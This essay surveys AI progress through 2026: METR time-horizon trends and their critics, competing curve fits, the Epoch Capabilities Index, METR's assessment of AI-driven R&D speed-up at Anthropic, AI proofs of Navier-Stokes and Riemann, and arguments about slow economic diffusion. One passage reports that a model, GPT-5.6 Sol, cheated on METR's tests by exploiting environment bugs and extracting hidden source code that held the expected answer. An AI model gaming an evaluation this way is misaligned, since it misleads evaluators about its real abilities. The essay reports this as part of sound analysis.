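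Judgement is harder to test. For the November update, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is evidence of progress on work without checkable answers, but two verbal ratings are not enough to calculate a doubling time. The sceptic Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and said the poor results did not surprise him.

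The strongest objection comes from data on work inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared OpenAI's and Google's records of their staff's tasks with an extrapolation of METR's trend. The extrapolation gave a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success on 1 September. That was 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his central estimate for Google (about 9 minutes).

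Much of this gap comes from the extrapolation. METR's own figure of 27 hours is the horizon at 50% success. If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same as for GPT-5, the 80% horizon is about five hours, which would still be 25 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Some of the remaining gap may come from tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an AI has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

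Naam's evidence about speed matters more to this question. He found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts predicted. Four months at one company can't establish a trend, but if the slower growth continues, exponential growth on METR's tasks will be a poor guide to growth in useful work.

### How reliable are the hours?

A 50% success rate is low for most purposes, such as preparing tax returns. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) put the 80% horizon at roughly a quarter of the 50% horizon and say that the horizon for near-perfect work is far shorter still. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times as long as its 80% horizon.

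This objection concerns the level of AI abilities and has little bearing on how fast they are growing. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% success rates. The factor of 5.5 between the two time horizons is about two and a half doublings, so at the current pace, if a model can do a task half the time, its successor about nine months later should do it 80% of the time. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

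The most recent measurements are the least certain because there are few long tasks. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) said in a February progress report that the tasks were becoming too easy for the models, and in May it labelled measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The November update added longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. Two attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time.

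Cheating also makes time-horizon estimates less certain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored runs with cheating.

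Human timings are noisy too. METR ignores failed attempts, so a task that two people failed and a third finished in four hours counts as a four-hour task. ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the calculation in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to account for failures and the small number of attempts. Counting failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the differences between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

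A 2.3-fold error would move the dates in the first row of the table by only about four months. The doubling time itself could change if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because the times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the times for easier ones. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

Equal increases in time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth was probably easier than it looked. But the best models had passed one hour by spring 2025, so this cannot explain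 why their horizons have grown faster since then.

### A different curve for the same data

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) of the University of Pennsylvania argue that METR's data fit a slowdown at least as well as continued exponential growth. They used METR's results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They first fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. Its steepest point, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025. METR had also fitted a sigmoid, but found that the steepest point was far in the future.

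The second model gives a reason for a slowdown. It divides ability into a base part, which comes from model size, data and ordinary training, and a reasoning part, which comes from training models to write out chains of intermediate steps. The two multiply, because reasoning is worth little without a good base model:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the scale of each part. In the main version both parts follow sigmoids. The base part passed its turning point on 21 November 2024, two months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and the model predicted that the reasoning part would pass its own on 6 June 2026. Progress would then level off unless someone found another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

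The paper also proves that a series of such technologies can look exponential. If *k* technologies each follow a sigmoid, and their turning points come at regular intervals, their product grows as *e*^(*kx*) before the first turning point, where *x* is time. The growth rate then falls by about one as each technology matures, and growth stops after the last turning point. Observers who see only the early part might extrapolate the exponential far beyond its end.

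Ge and colleagues compared five curves by their mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and measured horizons. The square root of that average gives a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two parts, both sigmoids | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
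| Two parts, both flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two parts, both exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

This comparison favours the single sigmoid, because Ge and colleagues chose it to minimise the error in minutes. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for every model. When the error is measured in minutes, a 10% miss on GPT-5 matters more than a tenfold miss on GPT-2, whose horizon was a few seconds. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, that their two-part models have more adjustable numbers than METR's, and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it. They present the result as a plausible alternative and do not claim to have ruled out exponential growth.

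Later measurements do not fit either of their main curves. A sigmoid reaches half its final height at its turning point. METR put the best model of April 2025 at 1 hour 32 minutes and the best of July at 1 hour 50 minutes, so a turning point in June implies a ceiling of between three and four hours. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 50 minutes, a figure discussed in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) in January, a month before the paper's date. For Opus 4.6, even the bottom of the confidence interval was above four hours.

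The two-part model's forecast held up a little longer. It stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, when the horizon would have been five to seven hours. By then the base part was levelling off and the reasoning part was already halfway to its ceiling, so the model allowed little more than one further doubling, to perhaps 10 or 15 hours. In November, METR reported a horizon of 27 hours on harder tasks and found that the doubling time had shortened.

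A defender could say that a new breakthrough sustained the trend, which the paper allows for. They would have to name the breakthrough, since almost any continued growth could otherwise count as consistent with the theory. The model also assumed that base ability had levelled off because scaling had become too expensive, but developers have since trained much larger models.

These results refute two particular curves, but a slowdown could still begin next year. METR notes that the early part of a sigmoid looks exponential, and that tiny differences in the data can then produce very different ceilings. METR gives this as its reason for not fitting sigmoids, but it also means that a good exponential fit is very little evidence of when growth will end.

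### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from different benchmarks, so it can keep tracking progress after any one of them saturates. Some models have been tested on both an old benchmark and its harder successor. Epoch AI uses these overlaps to estimate every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together, much as examiners can compare pupils who sat different papers if enough of them answered some of the same questions.

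The unit is arbitrary, so scores are meaningful only relative to each other. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. Astra led in mathematics with 170, while Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. Published scores can shift by a few points, as Epoch AI listed Astra at 169 in November. It also gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point gain represents about four months of progress at that rate.

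The index rises roughly in a straight line, while time horizons for the same models rise exponentially. Both can be true if each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about the same number of points on the index. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody can settle whether AI is "improving exponentially" without a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. No such scale exists for AI. The length of software task AI can complete has grown exponentially, but "AI ability is growing exponentially" has no clear meaning. A change of pace is slightly easier to detect, especially if it appears on several scales.

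Epoch AI looked for a speed-up on four measures and found one on three of them, mostly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve without outside tools, showed no speed-up. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of results on that measure from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a speed-up there. The speed-up is real in the areas where developers have focused their training, but its extent elsewhere is uncertain.

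Different measures also give conflicting pictures of the most recent months. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR note of 5 December on this discrepancy. OpenAI's data on how well its models predict text, the quantity that scaling laws describe, show a break from the earlier trend, but the ECI and METR's own index do not. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers.

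### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The main public evidence that AI abilities are growing exponentially comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures.

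METR used Anthropic's version of the ECI, which includes models that the company has not released. Scores rose by about 15 points a year between March 2024 and October 2025, and by about 29 points a year after that, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

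The result depends partly on which models one counts. With models from all developers included, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Other choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

A sceptic might also suspect that the apparent acceleration was a single jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could fit a one-off jump with Mythos, Anthropic's largest line of models, and an otherwise unchanged pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump also fits well if progress afterwards is 1.63 times as fast as before. On that reading, part of the gain METR measured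 was a one-off, but most of the speed-up remains.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but said this was substantially uncertain. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) therefore put the speed-up due to AI at 1.7 times and shortened its forecasts. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025.

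Readers can't check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. This included estimates of progress in algorithms, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety and other research. METR took no payment beyond free use of the models, and it openly criticised the redactions, but it noted that it might lose access in future because of such criticism.

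The redactions weaken the public case but don't suggest that METR is wrong. Its staff saw the data and could have reported a smaller effect. METR disagreed with Anthropic on a related point in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), saying that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Still, the speed-up was measured on benchmarks that are increasingly saturated, and METR says that the link to broader ability is uncertain. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

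Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the gains compound, simple extrapolation would imply superintelligence within a year. In a stylised example, research already runs at twice its old speed, and the speed doubles again after each further year's worth of progress, measured at the old rate. The first year's worth takes six months, the next takes three months, and the one after that takes six weeks. However many follow, the total never exceeds twelve months.

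Sceptics reply that the first doubling may be the easiest. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 55 spent on planning, programming and analysis and 45 spent waiting for experiments to run. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the project takes about 50 days, so research has doubled in speed. If a much better model then did that part instantly, the project would still take 45 days, because the experiments would take as long as before. The better model would have raised the speed-up only from about 2.0 times to 2.2.

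Better AI could also shorten the wait for experiments, by choosing more informative ones or finding ways to run them on fewer chips. Those improvements may become harder to find, as usually happens when a field matures. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the assessment found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. That would be important evidence against the sceptics, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

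METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers saw early signs that this might change soon. Sceptics can reasonably see this as a remaining bottleneck. It also means that Anthropic roughly doubled its pace while people were still doing much of the most important work, so there may be a further speed-up if AI learns to do that work too.

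## Have the claims about what AI cannot do held up?

Fast progress on measurable tasks doesn't show that present methods can do everything. Several critics think these methods lack something that more data and computing power will not supply, and most have named things that AI would therefore fail to do. AI has since done many of those things, but not all.

### Text without meaning

The argument behind the phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from a 2020 paper by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. They defined meaning as the connection between words and what a speaker intends to communicate. Text contains the words but not the speaker's intentions, so they concluded that a program trained only on text could not learn meaning, however much text it was given.

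Bender and Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands, picks up the statistical patterns in two people's messages, and starts answering in place of one of them. It might manage small talk. But if the other person wrote that a bear was chasing her and asked how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus would be no help, because it knows nothing about bears or sticks. Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, and its replies were useless. They also argued that a model that had read only source code, without seeing what the programs did, could not learn to run a program.

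Language models now give sensible advice about bears, and they write and test software. They no longer learn from text alone, since reinforcement learning shows them whether their programs work, and Bender and Koller could say this in reply. But models were already giving useful practical advice before such training became important. Bender can still say that a program means nothing by its words because it intends nothing, but this version of the claim no longer predicts which tasks AI will fail at.

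Piper (2025), in *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress*, describes a cruder, popular version of Bender's claim, that AI can only repeat its inputs, and calls it misleading. Bender's own phrase allowed for new combinations of words, so a new sentence or poem would not refute her. A new and correct proof of a famous conjecture is harder to explain as a by-product of fluent phrasing.

### Learning from a few examples

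François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in 2019 that his field was confusing skill with intelligence. A program can become skilled at almost anything with enough practice. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns limited experience into new skills, and he designed a test of it, now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for example by filling in all the closed shapes. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Because the rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, practice should help less than on an ordinary exam.

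The results supported Chollet for five years. Language models grew much larger, yet in mid-2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o still solved only about 5% of the puzzles, which most people find easy. Chollet said that scaling up such models would not be enough. That December an early version of o3 scored 76%, and 88% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet called it a genuine breakthrough. He could fairly say that o3 differed from the models he had doubted, because it wrote out long chains of reasoning before answering. But anyone who had taken his view as a forecast of AI's near-term progress was wrong within six months.

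o3 scored about 3% on a harder version released in March 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached about 85% eleven months later. Chollet's organisation then replaced the puzzles with small video games without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules. When this third version launched in March 2026, people could complete all the games and the leading models scored below 1%. A low score at launch is weak evidence of a lasting limit, given how quickly models caught up on the second version.

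Chollet's point about efficiency has held up better than his doubts about particular scores. The encyclopaedia-length answer that Ord described was o3's attempt at one of these grid puzzles. A system that has to do so much work to find a simple rule does not learn as people do, even if it gets the rule right.

### From Olympiad problems to open ones

Mathematics is the best test of whether AI can produce something new, because a proof can be well written and still be wrong. In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reasonably asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, why models that had memorised so much human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery.

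In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, so the models could not have memorised the solutions. But the organisers had already solved them, and the contest is for school pupils. Todd (2026) recalls in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw what came next. Schmidt made his forecast that same month, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Most AI researchers would probably have agreed with Marcus, since their median forecast for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054.

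Todd had also expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and doing original research, but the gap turned out to be small. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, and AI models solved open problems in the same months. Smithsonian Magazine reports that an OpenAI model solved a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. In October OpenAI released solutions to hundreds more open problems. Of the two most important results, one came before that release and one came after.

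### The Navier-Stokes problem

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could reach infinite speed in a finite time, which would mean the equations break down. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that its AI had proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In the solution, a vortex spirals inwards, stretching and shrinking as it speeds up, while its energy stays finite. This is difficult to achieve because terms in the equations grow without limit and must cancel almost exactly for the remaining force to be smooth.

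OpenAI's staff had started a week earlier, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They set an unreleased model to work on all six that were still open. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Some groups of agents tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others tried to disprove it. After nearly 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without friction, the staff moved agents from other problems to this one, showed them that result, and passed the best ideas from group to group. A group of about 10,000 agents had a proof 88 hours after the start. Another model then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

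Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces the central idea of the solution to two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. While most specialists relied on computer simulations, the two men built singular flows by hand, combining an infinite series of smooth "layers". Their construction needed an outside force that was not smooth, which the prize problem does not allow. The AI found a way to keep the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

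The AI's use of an existing method counts against the idea that it solved the problem from nothing, but human mathematicians also build on each other's methods. The remaining step was hard enough that specialists who knew the method had not managed it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's conjecture of 1859 implies a tight limit on how far the number of primes up to any point can differ from a standard estimate. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had tried to prove it and failed, but that the attempt had produced a smaller new result. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof he had found with Claude.

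By Alpöge's account, he and Claude both contributed substantially. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the work, starting with an easier version of the problem and then moving to a setting that might let them combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof therefore shows what an expert and an AI can do together, but it is weaker evidence of what Claude would have done if a beginner had asked it for a proof.

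### Why memorised answers cannot explain the proofs

Contamination can't explain the Riemann proof, because no proof existed for Claude to memorise. Claude might still have produced a long, plausible and wrong argument, as people often do. Around the same time, a mathematician at Stanford posted another author's draft proof of a broader version, written without AI. Within hours, readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

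Lean rules out that kind of error, as long as the formal statement is right. If a file defined "prime" incorrectly, for example, Lean could accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. In this case, mathematicians had written the formal statement before any proof existed, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) records, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Claude's argument.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains how volunteers checked the proof within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that its conclusion matched the agreed statement, and several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted every step. Two of those programs have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland,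 2026) adds that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof has no hidden assumptions.

The Navier-Stokes result raises a different question about training data. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working with Alpöge on closely related problems for almost a year, and they had put their drafts into OpenAI's programming tool. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions but got no answer. OpenAI later denied that its staff or agents had seen the work. It said that anonymised data from the pair's sessions was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out.

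Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that OpenAI's proof used a similar method to Buckmaster and Alpöge's. That is weak evidence of a leak, because both teams had built on the published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. A leak also could not have supplied the whole answer, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had a checked proof only for fluids without friction and an unverified one for an easier version of Navier-Stokes. If the model had learned from their drafts, they would deserve more of the credit, but the final proof would still be new.

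### Proofs that nobody understands

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must give people insight, and that these AI proofs do not. The Riemann proof is 17 million lines long. Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in computer-checked mathematics, said soon after its release that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him the most horrendous he had ever read. Others have started to explain the Riemann proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo prepared a provisional 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026).

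De Toffoli and Duede make a good case that mathematicians want more than a guarantee that a theorem is true, but that doesn't show that AI is less capable than it seems. Critics such as Marcus had said that a lack of understanding would stop machines from solving hard problems. Either Claude understood what it was doing, and they were wrong that machines lack understanding, or it didn't, and understanding matters less to solving such problems than they thought.

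Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will remember the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans in arguably the hardest kind of mental work. But chess showed that how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it will be for machines. In both cases, people had stated the problem exactly long before, a wrong step did little harm, and a computer could check the result. OpenAI also spent millions of dollars on computing, and its agents announced nothing comparable on the other five prize problems they had started.

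In *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*, Neuroskeptic (2026) asks what such results mean for fields that depend on experiments. A biologist with a new idea about a disease may have to grow cells for weeks to test it, and the result may be ambiguous. Ten thousand agents could suggest more ideas, but they could not make the cells grow faster. The proofs also don't show how well AI would choose among those ideas, or whether it would notice that the original question was a bad one.

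### The physical world

Yann LeCun argues that text leaves out most of what people know about the world. In a 2022 interview, he gave the example that if you push a table, an object on it moves too. He believed that no text explained this, and said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. By the next year, models were correctly answering questions about what happens to the object. Evidently the information was in the text, spread across many descriptions of people moving things.

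He also offered a mathematical reason why long answers should fail. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can never get back. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is then

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

If a model makes an error on one token in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of staying correct, and a 10,000-token answer has a chance of about one in 22,000.

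OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 130 billion tokens on the Navier-Stokes problem, or 13 million each if shared equally among 10,000 agents. Even at one fatal error per million tokens, the formula would give each agent about a two-in-a-million chance of avoiding a fatal error. The arithmetic is correct, but the formula wrongly assumes that errors are permanent. Models can go back and fix mistakes they notice, and other agents or a program can catch the ones they miss.

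LeCun's claims about physical action are better supported. He often points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours and that a child can clear a dinner table without special training. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid robot and tested them on ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

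This result is remarkable for a general-purpose language model, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that such models contain no knowledge of physical space. But the robot is still far too unreliable for a home. If clearing a table took five steps, each with the same 61% chance of success, and a failure at any step spoiled the job, the robot would succeed about 8% of the time (0.61⁵ ≈ 0.08). Robots built and trained for one job can do better at it, but LeCun compares robots with a child who can do many jobs in a kitchen she has never seen.

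### Reasoning and reliability

Marcus thinks that neural networks learn patterns from examples without reliably grasping the rules behind them, so they fail on unfamiliar problems. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet on five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- Watch a film and say accurately what is going on.
- Read a novel and reliably answer questions about it.
- Work as a competent cook in any kitchen.
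- Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- Turn any published proof into a form that a computer can check.

The last prediction is already in doubt, three years before its deadline. OpenAI's model translated a new proof of a Millennium problem into Lean in 17 hours. Marcus wrote "arbitrary" proofs, so a strict reader could argue that a single paper AI can't translate would prove him right, but AI has overcome most of the difficulty he had in mind. His prediction about the cook is the most likely to hold.

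In June 2025 Marcus drew attention to an experiment in which Apple researchers gave reasoning models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle where the player moves a stack of discs between pegs, one disc at a time. The models failed completely once there were enough discs, even when the researchers gave them the method. Moving *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten discs and 32,767 for fifteen. Critics replied that the models were running out of room to write down their moves, and that the models could easily write a short program to solve the puzzle. The experiment was therefore poor evidence that the models could not reason. But it did show that they could not be trusted to apply a simple rule thousands of times without help, which is a weakness in an assistant that handles payrolls or prescriptions.

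Marcus can also cite the mathematics of 2026 in his favour, since he had long recommended combining neural networks with software that follows explicit rules, such as Lean. But at least in the Navier-Stokes case, the agents had already found the proof using neural networks before the translation into Lean began, and Lean was then used to confirm it.

Models are becoming more reliable, but the tasks they can do reliably are still much shorter than the longest they sometimes complete. By Todd's account, the time horizon at 80% success passed three hours in April 2026, when the best horizon at 50% success was about 12 hours. An agent with an 80% chance of success at each three-hour task will complete five in a row without a mistake only about a third of the time, and someone has to find the mistakes in the other two thirds. At the recent pace, though, models reach 80% success on a given task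 perhaps nine months after they reach 50%, and so far there is no sign of a fixed limit.

### Learning on the job

In June 2025 Patel, who had hired people and tried to use AI for the same work, wrote that the main thing language models lacked was the ability to improve with experience. A new employee may be little use for months, but she learns what her boss likes and why her last attempt failed. A model's internal numbers stay the same after its developers release it. Patel compared using one to teaching the saxophone by giving each student a single attempt and then writing notes for the next, which would not teach anyone to play however good the notes were.

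Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, makes a deeper version of the objection. He told Patel in September 2025 that language models learn to imitate what people say, whereas animals learn by acting and seeing what happens. He thinks this makes language models a dead end, and that truly intelligent systems will learn continually from their own experience.

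Developers have partly met Sutton's demand that AI learn from experience. Reinforcement learning teaches models from the results of their own actions, but this happens before release and mostly on problems whose answers can be checked automatically. When a model is later used in an office, its experience there changes only the notes and files it keeps.

Events since then support Patel's description more than Sutton's conclusion. Agents became useful, and AI solved famous problems, without any lasting learning on the job. Many ordinary jobs may need such learning more. A proof can be written from public knowledge, but an accountant relies on things learned over years with a client, such as which invoices are usually late. Time-horizon tasks are self-contained, so they don't test this kind of learning.

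Patel attached dates to his doubts, giving AI a 50% chance of being able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, including chasing up missing receipts, and the same chance of learning on the job as easily as a person by 2032.

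## Why are the economic effects smaller than the test results suggest?

Even if an AI could do a small business's taxes perfectly, the owner would still have to hear about it, trust it with her bank records and find out who pays the fine if it makes a mistake. She might stay with her accountant for years. The sceptical view that has held up best in 2026 is that delays like these slow AI's economic effects. This view can be true even if AI succeeds at every task, so AI's new proofs and benchmark records do not refute it.

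### Three stages at different speeds

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can stay in control of, and that it will change the economy and society over decades. A normal technology can still have major effects, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

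"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates three stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and makes them more capable. Most benchmarks measure only this stage. Innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption and diffusion follow as people and organisations start to use the products and rearrange their work around them. In an example from the legal review site Jotwell, creating a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion.

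Different things limit the speed of each stage. According to Prospect, safety is one reason why Narayanan and Kapoor, who have studied attempts to predict illness with AI in hospitals, expect most fields to take decades to adopt it. In a World Bank presentation, Narayanan also points to the electrification of factories. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. He adds that slow adoption can also slow innovation, because AI has already learned what it can from the internet and now needs to learn by doing.

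The AI Futures Project replied that AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology, and pointed to how many professionals already use it. One reader objected that using a chatbot is different from putting an AI in charge of a process. He said he still had to sign some documents in pen and fax them, four decades after people took up e-mail.

The figures in Narayanan's presentation support both sides. Adoption was very fast, with about 40% of American adults using generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours. He estimated the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. That is a quarter of the share of hours, which implies that AI makes people about 25% more productive while they use it.

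A better argument for promoters than the number of users is that AI could help speed up its own adoption. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, a capable AI could write the software that connects it to a company's records and teach the staff to use it. That would remove some of the delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Others would remain, because an AI would still need permission to treat patients, and a trial that follows patients for two years would take just as long if an AI designed it.

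In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan maintained the argument about jobs in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter that continues their essay, but conceded more about what AI can do. Google had announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the code, but they still counted the experiment as part of the mounting evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. They also limit the argument about delays to economic effects, because a criminal can use AI to attack a bank without waiting for any organisation to adopt it.

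Some people inside the industry expect the same delays. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the technology will keep improving very fast but spread "more slowly" than most people assume, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026).

### Acemoglu's multiplication

In 2024, Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won a Nobel prize that year, estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks.

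To find the share, Acemoglu started from research suggesting that AI could replace or assist people in nearly 20% of all tasks in the American labour market. But according to MIT Sloan, the university's business school, he thought companies could profitably use it in only about a quarter of these, or 4.6% of all tasks, because in the rest the setup cost might exceed the benefit. According to his column *Don't Believe the AI Hype*, experiments with early AI tools found average savings of 27% on labour costs, and labour is a little over half of the total cost of these tasks, so the overall saving is 14.4%.

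4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

That gain is spread over ten years, so it amounts to less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu thought investment in AI might raise the effect on GDP to between 1% and 1.5% over the decade.

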